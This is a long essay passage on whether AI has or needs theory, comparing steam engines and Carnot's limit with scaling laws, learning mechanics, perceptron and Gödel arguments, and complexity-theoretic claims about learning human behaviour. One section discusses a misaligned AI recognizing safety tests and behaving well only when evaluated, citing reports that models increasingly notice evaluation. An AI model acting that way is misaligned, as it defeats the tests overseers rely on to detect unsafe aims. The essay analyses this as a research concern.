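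Engineers improved the engine anyway, by measuring and tinkering. Around 1770 John Smeaton built a small experimental engine, varied its parts one at a time and used the results to nearly double the work that Newcomen's design got from a load of coal. James Watt, an instrument maker at the University of Glasgow, noticed while repairing a model engine that much of the steam went into reheating the cylinder, which a jet of cold water had just cooled. In 1765 he thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so that the cylinder could stay hot. His engines burned roughly a third as much coal as an ordinary Newcomen engine. In Cornwall, where coal was expensive, the mine manager Joel Lean began in 1811 to publish monthly figures for how much water each engine raised per bushel of coal. Engineers competed on that number, much as AI developers compete on benchmark scores, and the average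 roughly tripled in thirty years.

### What Carnot added

In *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* (1824), the French military engineer Sadi Carnot asked whether there is a limit to the work that a given amount of heat can do, and whether some other substance would do better than steam. Comparing existing engines could not answer these questions. Carnot imagined an ideal engine with no friction or leaks, which could also run backwards, using work to carry heat from a cold place to a hot one. If a rival engine got more work from the same heat and the same two temperatures, it could drive the ideal engine backwards, return all the heat to the hot side and still have work left over. That would be perpetual motion, which Carnot took to be impossible, so he concluded that no engine can beat the ideal one, whatever substance it uses.

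He reached this conclusion from a false assumption. Carnot thought of heat as a fluid that passes through an engine undiminished, as water passes over a mill wheel. In the 1840s James Joule's experiments showed that work turns into heat at a fixed rate, which suggested that an engine uses heat up. Rudolf Clausius in 1850 and William Thomson in 1851 repaired the argument. An engine turns part of the heat into work and has to give up the rest to something colder. On Thomson's absolute temperature scale, the largest fraction that any engine can turn into work is

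1 − *T*c/*T*h,

where *T*h is the temperature of the hot side and *T*c that of the cold side. If the steam is at the boiling point of water, 373 kelvins, and the surroundings are at 293 kelvins (20 °C), the limit is 1 − 293/373, or about 21 per cent.

Newcomen's engines turned perhaps half a per cent of the coal's heat into useful work, and Watt's about 3 per cent. Some of the loss happened in the boiler, so the comparison with the 21 per cent limit is rough, but it shows that the engines could still be much improved. Lean's monthly figures could show only which engine performed best. The formula also shows which changes would raise the limit. Steam at 453 kelvins, which takes about ten times atmospheric pressure, raises it to 35 per cent. Replacing the water with alcohol would not change it, because the formula contains only temperatures.

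Cornish engineers had already found by trial that high-pressure steam saved coal, so they did not need the theory for that. It was more useful for designing machines that did not exist yet. Rudolf Diesel learned about Carnot's limit as a student in Munich and set out in the 1890s to design an engine that would come close to it. His first plan needed pressures that no engine of the time could withstand, and he spent years changing it on the test bench to make it run. The engine he demonstrated in 1897 turned about 26 per cent of its fuel's heat into work, far more than any steam engine of the day. The theory had let him start from a design quite unlike the engines he knew, instead of making small improvements to an existing one by trial and error.

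### Alchemy in Long Beach

People who build neural networks have argued over whether they are in Newcomen's position. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted a prize at the field's main conference and told the audience that "machine learning has become alchemy." He granted that alchemists had invented useful ways to make glass, dyes and medicines, but said they had also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He thought alchemy was good enough for a photo-sharing app, but not for systems that help run health care or shape public debate.

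One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalization, a technique that rescales the numbers passing between a network's layers during training and makes training much faster. Its inventors said it worked by stopping the inputs to each layer from shifting as the earlier layers change, and engineers repeated this explanation although hardly anyone had tested it. Rahimi asked for simple experiments and simple theorems that people could build on.

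Yann LeCun, who then led Facebook's AI research, answered online that he fundamentally disagreed. He argued that theory has usually followed invention. People had telescopes before they had a theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics, and aeroplanes before a good theory of flight. He also thought that too much respect for theory had done harm, because for more than ten years most researchers had neglected neural networks, which worked, in favour of methods they could prove theorems about.

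LeCun is right that the machines came before the theory, if we allow for the science that Newcomen and Watt did have. But his examples are all inventions that later got a theory. The alchemists also built their furnaces first, and they never got a theory of how to make gold because gold cannot be made by chemical means. LeCun's history also does not answer Rahimi's point about health care, since a technology can develop in the normal order and still be unfit for some uses.

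A later experiment supported Rahimi's example. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and her colleagues at MIT tested the explanation of batch normalization by adding random noise after the rescaling, which made the inputs shift again. The networks still trained almost as quickly as before. Engineers had been using a good technique for the wrong reason. The experiment was fairly simple and could have been run as soon as the technique appeared, so the delay came from a lack of interest.

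### A mechanics of learning

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a theory has begun to follow the invention of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. They admit that engineers still find their methods largely by trial and error and that theory plays little role in daily practice. But they think researchers have an advantage that Perrin lacked when he studied molecules. Researchers know the exact rule by which a network's weights change, because people wrote it, and they can record every weight at every step. A theory is still difficult because a vast number of weights affect one another and the training data follow no simple pattern.

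They call the emerging theory learning mechanics, by analogy with the parts of physics that describe motion, and they offer five kinds of evidence for it. One is that mathematicians can solve some simple networks completely. Take a network with only two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, which multiplies its input by both. We want it to return its input unchanged, so the product *u* = *w*₁*w*₂ should become 1. If the loss is ½(1 − *u*)² and the weights start out equal, very small training steps change the product at the rate

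d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(1 − *u*),

where *t* is training time. If *u* starts at 0.001, the solution gives these values:

| Training time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the weights | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

Little happens at first, then the network learns most of the task in a short burst, then it slows down again. This happens because each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other weight, so two tiny weights grow slowly. The burst doesn't depend on an all-or-nothing scoring rule, and the equation gives its timing in advance. In 2013, Andrew Saxe and his colleagues worked out such solutions for larger networks that also work by multiplication. Practical networks also contain steps that are not simple multiplication, which make their equations much harder to solve.

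The second kind of evidence comes from mathematical limits. Physicists often treat a gas as if it had infinitely many molecules, because the averages then become exact, and theorists can similarly treat a layer of a network as infinitely wide. Simon and colleagues also cite simple empirical laws, such as scaling laws, and progress with hyperparameters, the settings people choose before training, such as the size of each step. Finally, they note that networks of different designs often represent the same data in similar ways, which suggests there is something general to explain.

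The work on hyperparameters has had the clearest practical use. The best step size usually changes as a network grows, so engineers had to search for it again at each size, which was expensive. In 2022 Greg Yang and his colleagues used an analysis of very wide networks to rescale the settings so that the best values stay nearly the same as the network grows. They tuned a network of 40 million weights and transferred its settings to one of 6.7 billion, which did better than the GPT-3 model of the same size. The tuning took about 7 per cent as much computation as training the large network once.

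There are few other successes like it. Most of the theory so far explains things engineers had already noticed, and they might have found the rescaling rules by trial and error too. The aim is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. Simon and colleagues want to predict averages over a whole network or training run, not to work out which procedure a particular network has learned. They hope another field, mechanistic interpretability, will do that by taking trained networks apart, as biologists do with organisms. Their case that some theory of training will exist is stronger than their case that it will be broad or useful.

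They also prefer accurate predictions of the average case to proofs about the worst case. A 2016 experiment shows why. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary image-processing networks on 50,000 pictures with random labels, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". The networks memorized all of them. A guarantee that covers everything such a network could learn must allow for memorization, so it can't rule out failure on new pictures. But the same networks do well on new pictures when they are trained with correct labels. Anyone who wants to predict what usually happens has to give up the guarantee. That is a reasonable trade for an engineer planning a training run, but a safety researcher may care more about the worst case.

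### A law with a floor

Scaling laws are the part of this science that people use most. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted their losses with the formula

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*.

*N* is the number of weights, and *D* is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training text. The second term is the loss due to the network's limited size, and the third is the loss due to the limited amount of training text. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinite network and infinite text, because nobody can perfectly predict what people will write next.

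In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered much of the original data from a graph in the paper and found that the published numbers fitted it badly. The stated margins of error were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs. Their corrected fit, which researchers now generally prefer, is

*L* = 1.82 + 482/*N*^0.348 + 2085/*D*^0.366.

DeepMind's model Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula's second term is then 0.081 and its third is 0.075, which gives a loss of about 1.97. An earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, had four times as many weights but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly the same amount of computation. Its terms are 0.050 and 0.132, which give a loss of 2.00. Hoffmann's team had concluded from smaller models that Gopher was too big for the amount of text it was trained on,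 and they built Chinchilla to test this. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. On one large collection of exam questions, it got about 67.5 per cent right, against 60 per cent for Gopher.

Training a model with *N* weights on *D* tokens of text takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so increasing both tenfold takes a hundred times as much computation.

| Weights | Tokens | Computation compared with Chinchilla | Predicted loss | Fall from the row above |
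|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.97 | |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.89 | 0.09 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 1.85 | 0.04 |

Each hundredfold increase in computation removes a little more than half of the remaining loss above the floor, so each one lowers the loss by less than the last. If developers add computation at a steady rate and change nothing else, the loss should fall more and more slowly.

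The floor *E* looks like a counterpart of Carnot's limit, but Carnot derived his limit from a general principle, so it holds even for engines that nobody has built. Hoffmann's team estimated *E* from a curve, for one kind of text, and the correction moved it from 1.69 to 1.82. Nobody has derived the exponents 0.348 and 0.366 from the rules of training either, and Simon and colleagues list predicting scaling laws among the field's open problems. They compare these laws to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which astronomers used for most of a century before Newton explained them.

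An unexplained law can still pass a risky test. While OpenAI was training GPT-4, its researchers accurately predicted the model's final loss on a body of the company's own code by extrapolating from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Their formula, like Hoffmann's, had a floor and a term that shrinks as computation grows. The small models were trained with the same methods as the large one, which mattered in the dispute that followed.

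### The bend in the curve

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, under the name log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 gives a perplexity of about 7, which means its average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among seven equally likely tokens. On OpenAI's code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that began to solve important open problems in mathematics about 0.76. These losses are lower than Chinchilla's mainly because code is more predictable than ordinary text.

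METR, which evaluates AI systems, plotted the loss figures for 13 models against their release dates. Cotra and Denain (2026) reported in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Someone who took the table above as a forecast would have expected the decline to slow.

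The result does not refute the scaling law, because the law relates loss to weights and text, and the horizontal axis of METR's plot is time. A scaling law also holds only for a fixed network design, training method and mixture of text. Similarly, under Boyle's law, halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure at a fixed temperature. If somebody heats the gas and the pressure triples, Boyle's law still stands. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computation, and a smaller part to AI's own contributions. A user of the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), gives a similar but more detailed account in *gw's Shortform*. By gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up its main phase of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, along with the computation it had been unable to use. If that is right, progress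 was unusually slow in those two years, rather than unusually fast afterwards.

Part of the bend could also come from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord worries about this, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, which considers it possible but unlikely. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, after GPT-4, and the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose a model's total loss on a file is 100. If the old tokenizer cuts the file into 100 tokens, the loss per token is 1.00, but if a new one cuts it into 90 longer tokens, the loss per token is 1.11, though the model predicts the file equally well. Without a correction, this change would hide some of the progress before 2026 and make the later progress look more sudden. It would not explain the steep fall among the most recent models if they all use the newer tokenizer.

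The figures are even harder to interpret because OpenAI does not know the floor, which is how much of its code is unpredictable in principle. Suppose, for illustration, that the exponents for ordinary text also held for this code. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 by the same methods would then take about five times as much computation if the floor were 0.30, and about 125 times as much if it were 0.65.

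Explaining the bend by changed conditions is risky. If researchers can adjust the constants every time a new model misses the curve, no loss could count against the law, and they would be treating it as Vulcan's defenders treated their planet. A fair test would fix the method first. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, treats each year's methods as having their own scaling curve and describes how a company could compare two of them. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the curve for its 2025 methods shows that they would have needed 10²⁶ to do as well, so the new methods are about three times as efficient. He adds that some inventions help large models much more than small ones, so the company should also try the new methods at the old scale.

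If OpenAI trained a series of small models by its 2026 methods and the large ones fell on the same curve, the law would have held under new conditions. If they fell well below it, the law would have failed. OpenAI's researchers may already know the answer, but the published figures do not include the size of the models, the amount of text or the computation, so outsiders can't check. The bend does show that drawing a straight line through past losses is an unreliable way to predict a future date, and extending the new, steeper line is no better supported.

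A correct forecast of loss would also leave much of the debate about AI untouched. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI. He regards loss as an excellent research tool, but it measures a model before the later stage of training that teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. The Chinese technology site behind IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his comparison with an index of general capability that Anthropic uses:

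| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different abilities, and the model with the lowest loss is not the most able. OpenAI holds that lower loss has brought each new generation of abilities, but concedes that nobody could have known beforehand which ability would appear at which loss. It expects further "transformative capabilities" at losses between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. An engineer who knew Carnot's formula could at least calculate how much more water a better engine might pump.

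### Performance in place of understanding

In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that modern deep learning has advanced mainly through operational rigour, which means that a system performs reliably in use. He distinguishes this from conceptual rigour, which means clear terms, and epistemic rigour, which means well-founded knowledge. Researchers start from a result they can reproduce, change something and keep the change if the score goes up, as Smeaton did with his engine. They seldom derive a prediction and then test it.

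Nguyen contrasts this with the established sciences, where he says reliable technology typically comes from understanding. The steam engine doesn't fit that contrast well, since it was in use throughout Britain before Carnot was born. His other contrast, about how widely the theories apply, is more convincing. The gravity that people measure on the ground also holds the Moon in its orbit. But researchers can usually trust a regularity about neural networks, such as that more computation tends to help, only for systems much like those on which they found it.

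A machine's performance can stand in for understanding as long as its failures show up in performance. An engine that wasted heat burned more coal, and the mine owner saw it in his bills. Boiler explosions were a worse problem. They killed many people as engineers raised the pressure, and Carnot's formula was no help because it does not cover the strength of iron plates. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, with money from the US government, burst boilers on purpose to learn what made them fail. The investigators could learn this from tests because a boiler does not behave differently when someone is testing it.

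Misalignment may not show up in this way. A system that shares its developers' aims will do well in a safety test, but so will a system with other aims that recognizes the test and behaves accordingly. Nobody could tell the two apart by their scores. IT之家 reports figures from Kaplan in which Anthropic's larger models score better on misalignment than its smaller ones, with 2.67 for Fable 5.2 against 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 (lower is better). Kaplan warns that these scores are harder to interpret because models have become more aware of when they are being evaluated. If a change improves such a score, developers do not know whether the model has moved closer to sharing their aims or to recognizing the test and behaving accordingly.

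This gives even someone who agrees with LeCun about the order of invention a reason to want a theory of AI safety. But learning mechanics, in its present form, is not that theory. A system can perform excellently on average and still do something disastrous once in a million conversations, which would be a thousand times in a billion conversations. Simon and colleagues hope mainly to help indirectly, by giving interpretability researchers firmer foundations and regulators a clear description of what they regulate.

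### Problems without a short theory

There may also be abilities with no compact theory. David Marr, a British neuroscientist who studied vision at MIT, raised this possibility in *Artificial Intelligence: A Personal View* (1977). He divided the field's problems by the kind of explanation they allow. Some have a Type 1 theory, which states what a system has to compute and why, independently of how it does so. His example was the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal such as a sound into pure tones. It can be defined in one line and calculated by several different procedures.

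Marr called a theory Type 2 when the problem it covers is solved by a great many processes acting at once, and no description of their interaction is simpler than the interaction itself. He suggested protein folding as an example. A huge number of small forces fold a protein's long chain into a particular shape, and there may be no principle from which anyone could predict that shape without tracking all of them.

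Marr worried that researchers would write a large program that imitated some human ability and would learn nothing from its success. If the ability had a Type 1 theory, the program would only hide it. He also saw that failing to find such a theory does not show that there isn't one, just as failing to find a shorter program, in Kolmogorov's sense, does not show that none exists.

In 2020 DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. Its designers built in some knowledge of chemistry and geometry, but most of what the network uses is in tens of millions of weights fitted to known structures, and nobody has turned those weights into a short set of rules. So people can now predict the result of protein folding, Marr's example, without the kind of theory he would have called Type 1. Biologists can check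 each prediction against a measured structure, and often do.

For some abilities, the equations deBoer asks for may not exist. Claims about those abilities could still be tested, as AlphaFold's predictions can be, and learning mechanics could still succeed. Biologists can state the principle of natural selection in a few sentences, but nobody can derive the anatomy of a hedgehog from it. Neural networks may be similar. Theorists might one day calculate how quickly a network will learn and what loss it will reach, but other researchers would still have to study its internals or observe its behavior to find out what it had learned to do.

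## Has any theorem shown that machines cannot match human intelligence?

DeBoer asks people who believe in the singularity for a proof. Some sceptics have offered a proof that no machine can match human intelligence. A theorem about computers could cover machines that nobody has built yet, just as Bell's theorem covers local theories that nobody has thought of yet. But theorems are about mathematical objects, so each of these arguments also needs a premise that connects those objects with real machines and real people, and that premise has caused more trouble than the mathematics.

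### Two switches and one light

In the late 1950s the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an early neural network. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 if it isn't. Rosenblatt also had a rule for training it. The US Navy, which paid for the work, told reporters in 1958 that it expected a machine that would walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence.

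Marvin Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert worked out what such a machine can't do in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). The best-known example is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two things is true. Many staircases have a light that works this way, with one switch upstairs and one downstairs. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for one that is down, let *w*₁ and *w*₂ be the weights, and let *t* be the threshold. To work the light, the perceptron has to meet four conditions:

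| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Light | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | off | 0 ≤ *t* |
| 1 | 0 | on | *w*₁ > *t* |
| 0 | 1 | on | *w*₂ > *t* |
| 1 | 1 | off | *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t* |

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least as large as *t*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ > *t*, which contradicts the last condition. No choice of weights will work, so training cannot find one.

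Minsky and Papert also proved much more general results. They allowed the perceptron a layer of fixed detectors, each covering some or all of a picture, and showed that it can determine whether the number of black dots is odd or even only if at least one detector covers the whole picture.

They knew that a second layer of adjustable units solves the problem with the light. Suppose unit A switches on when *x*₁ + *x*₂ is above 0.5, meaning at least one switch is up, and unit B switches on when the sum is above 1.5, meaning both are up. A final unit that switches on when A − B is above 0.5 then computes exclusive-or. But they doubted that anyone could train such a network, because Rosenblatt's rule adjusted only the last layer of weights. Their "intuitive judgment" was that the extension to several layers was "sterile", and they called testing that judgment an important research problem.

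Many readers took the theorem to apply to neural networks in general. Research on them shrank in the 1970s, though historians disagree about how much the book had to do with it. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that networks of several layers could be trained by backpropagation, a method of calculating how a small change in each weight would alter the error. Their networks learned exclusive-or, among other tasks. By 1989 mathematicians had proved that a network with a single layer between input and output can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy, if that layer is wide enough.

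The 1969 theorem about the perceptron still holds. But pessimism about neural networks also depended on the assumption that adding layers wouldn't help in practice, which Minsky and Papert had labelled a guess and which proved wrong.

### Gödel's sentence

Another argument covers every possible computer. It starts from a theorem that the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Let *F* be a formal system, which is a set of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to check any proof. Suppose *F* includes ordinary arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a statement *G* about whole numbers that is true exactly if *F* contains no proof of *G*. If *F* did contain a proof of *G*, a calculation within *F* could confirm that the proof exists, so *F* would also prove that *G* is false. That would make *F* inconsistent. So if *F* is consistent, it can't prove *G*, and *G* is therefore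 true.

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas applied Gödel's incompleteness theorem to minds in 1961. He argued that the statements a computer can prove are the theorems of some formal system *F*. That system has a Gödel sentence, which the computer can't prove but we can see is true. He concluded that no computer is equivalent to a human mind. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

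The extra premise is that we can see the truth of *G* for whichever system might match our own reasoning. But Gödel's argument shows only that *G* is true if *F* is consistent, and the American philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that *F* can prove this conditional statement too. To do better than the machine, we would have to know that *F* is consistent. If *F* completely describes how a person reasons about mathematics, it would be a program too large for anyone to survey. We may be machines that can't find out whether our own program is consistent.

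Good mathematicians have been wrong about this. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from principles that he took to be laws of logic, one of which allowed him to form a collection from any property. In 1902, while his second volume was at the printer, Bertrand Russell wrote to him that this principle led to a contradiction, because the collection of all collections that are not members of themselves would be a member of itself exactly when it was not.

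Lucas's answer to such cases was that people who find a contradiction withdraw something, whereas in an inconsistent formal system one can prove anything, including that 0 = 1. But a programmer can also write a program that withdraws a claim when it finds a contradiction, and the claims it ends up with need not be the theorems of any system that we know to be consistent. Alan Turing, who founded the theory of computation, had made the point in 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent."

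In his second book, Penrose tried to avoid the difficulty by assuming that we know our mathematical reasoning is sound. He then argued that a contradiction follows if we also assume that we are some particular machine. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the first assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not we are machines.

In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley showed that a Gödel sentence would prove little about ability. His example was the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can see that it's true and say so, but that doesn't make Lucas less intelligent. Gödel was inclined to think that the mind is not a machine, but he claimed only that either the mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve.

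In *Will AI Succeed?*, Rapaport (2022) compares arguments that machines cannot match human intelligence with Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Mathematicians accepted Turing's proof, but they have not similarly accepted any proof that thinking is beyond computers. Rapaport wrote the essay for the "yes" side of a debate, but he concludes only that there is no known logical or mathematical reason why AI can't succeed, leaving physical limits aside.

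Penrose's argument also suggests that computers should lag behind people in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Mint's *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*. A follower of Penrose can answer that Claude proved the hypothesis without understanding it, which may be true, but Gödel's theorem is about what a system can prove, not what understanding feels like.

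### Learning to behave like a person

No theorem about what computers can do with unlimited time is likely to rule out a machine that behaves like a person. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a program that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a table. With 30 different characters there are about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ possible texts of 1,000 characters, so nobody could store the table. But the table is finite, as is everything a person could say or hear in a lifetime, so a computer could in principle use such a table to produce any behaviour a human could. The more promising question is what machines can do with realistic time and memory. Computational complexity theory studies such limits, and Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that it bears on the debate over machine minds.

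van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, use complexity theory to argue that nobody will build human-like AI by learning from data in the next few decades. They accept that human thought is a kind of computation, so they don't deny that such a machine is possible in principle. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect records of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She wants a program *A* whose behaviour is slightly more human than random behaviour:

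Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

Here *s* is a situation that takes *n* bits to describe, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours people might show in that situation. If people might show 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours, a behaviour chosen at random looks human 1 per cent of the time. The margin *ε* over chance can be as small as 1/*n*², which is 0.01 per cent for a situation of 100 bits, so looking human 1.01 per cent of the time would be enough. Her method may even fail on most attempts. The program's length is also limited to *K*, which stands for her computer's memory.

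Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no method can do this in reasonable time, which in complexity theory means time that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. They call this the Ingenia theorem. Their proof is a reduction, meaning they show how a fast solution to Ingenia's problem would give a fast solution to another problem that researchers already believe is hard.

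That other problem is Perfect-vs-Chance. Somebody supplies examples, each a string of *n* bits with an answer of 0 or 1, and guarantees that either a short and fast program gives the right answer every time, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which. Anyone with a fast method for Ingenia's problem could run it on these examples several times, test each resulting program on new examples, and keep the best one. If that program clearly beat a coin, a perfect program must exist, and if it didn't, almost certainly none does.

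Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022) that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, which is evidence that the problem is hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Checking a list of 300 is easy, but nobody knows a much faster way to find one than trying every group. A fast solution to an NP-hard problem would give fast solutions to every problem in NP.

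The Ingenia theorem assumes that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithm, even one that makes random choices and occasionally gives a wrong answer. Nearly all complexity theorists believe this, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also show that P, the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, is not equal to NP. Fortnow calls the P versus NP question the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof.

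In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the Toronto computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy identifies a more serious problem with the theorem. The reduction gives Ingenia's method examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with people. A method that learned human behaviour very well might fail on these examples, and then the reduction would not work. The appendix avoids this problem by assuming that the method succeeds "regardless of the distribution" of the data. But the theorem then shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known in some form since the 1980s.

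Guerzhoy shows that the same proof, if it were valid, would also mean that no machine can learn to recognize the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. A neural network did this well in 2012. The proof would apply equally to telling bright pictures from dark ones, because nothing in it depends on the data coming from human behaviour. He compares the mistake to calling one particular logic puzzle hard because it belongs to a family that includes hard puzzles.

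Human behaviour has many regularities that a learner can exploit. People who play chess mostly make legal moves, and people who write English mostly use English words. Guerzhoy notes that engineers also build assumptions about the data into their networks. For example, they design networks for photographs to detect the same pattern in every part of the picture. A method whose assumptions fit one kind of data may learn quickly from it even though it fails on others.

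Van Rooij and colleagues simplified Ingenia's problem in several ways, such as giving her perfect data, and concluded that the real problem must be even harder. But they also made her problem harder by requiring her to cope with arbitrary data, so their conclusion does not follow. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij considers it important that the data are not wholly arbitrary, because a fast process must be able to generate them. That restriction excludes very little, since a fast process can also generate the output of a cipher, which nobody can learn to predict without the key.

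A defender of such a proof could look for human behaviour that is as hard to learn as a cipher, since people can carry out all sorts of algorithms with pen and paper. Guerzhoy answers that if the data include the working on the paper, the algorithm may be easy to learn. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret key, no one would expect a machine or another person to learn it. He argues that nobody has proved human behaviour unlearnable, but he doesn't claim that it is learnable.

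The limit *K* weakens the theorem further. In Hirahara's hard cases, the answer always depends on whether an odd or even number of bits in some fixed selection of the *n* bits are 1. Hirahara points out that a selection that fits the examples can be found quickly by solving linear equations. The hard part is deciding whether a much shorter program would give the same answers. But writing down the selection takes only about *n* bits, so Ingenia could solve all of these cases if her program were allowed to be a little longer than the description of a single situation. Real models can be much larger than their inputs. Chinchilla, for example, had 70 billion weights but processed only a few thousand tokens at a time. Van Rooij and colleagues could avoid this problem by assuming instead that secure ciphers exist, which would make some data unlearnable even with plenty of memory, but they would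 still have to show that human behaviour is like a cipher.

### When an assumption fails

Conditional theorems are common in computer science, and in October 2026 many of them lost their support in a single week. They relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has *n* true-or-false variables and a list of conditions such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true", with at most three variables in each. The task is to decide whether any assignment meets all the conditions. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to the hypothesis, there is some constant *c* above zero such that every algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps. A better algorithm could therefore reduce the exponent, but it could not eliminate the exponential growth.

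OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes this, with a computer-checked proof. As Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, the number of steps is roughly 2 raised to the power of

*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*),

multiplied by a constant. The square root grows faster than log log *n*, so as *n* increases the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of *n* and eventually falls below *cn*, whatever *c* is. But this happens extremely slowly. If we take logarithms to base 2 and assume that the constant is 1, we get these values:

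| Number of variables | Exponent as a fraction of *n* |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.97 |
| 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) | 0.66 |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.13 |

Nobody will write down a puzzle with 10³⁰ variables, so the refutation matters for theory but not practice. Anthropic published its own refutation hours after OpenAI's announcement. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), Anthropic's paper states that the result has no bearing on solving real formulas.

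Researchers had used the hypothesis to prove many statements of the form "if it is true, this problem has no faster algorithm", including one that finding a group of mutual friends in a network of *n* people takes exponential time. These theorems remain valid, because their conclusions still follow from the hypothesis, but they no longer give anyone a reason to believe those conclusions. The conclusions may still be true, according to Computational Complexity. Theorists now have to find other arguments for them or look for faster algorithms. The complexity theorist Ryan Williams had long doubted the hypothesis, while Paturi was surprised, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*.

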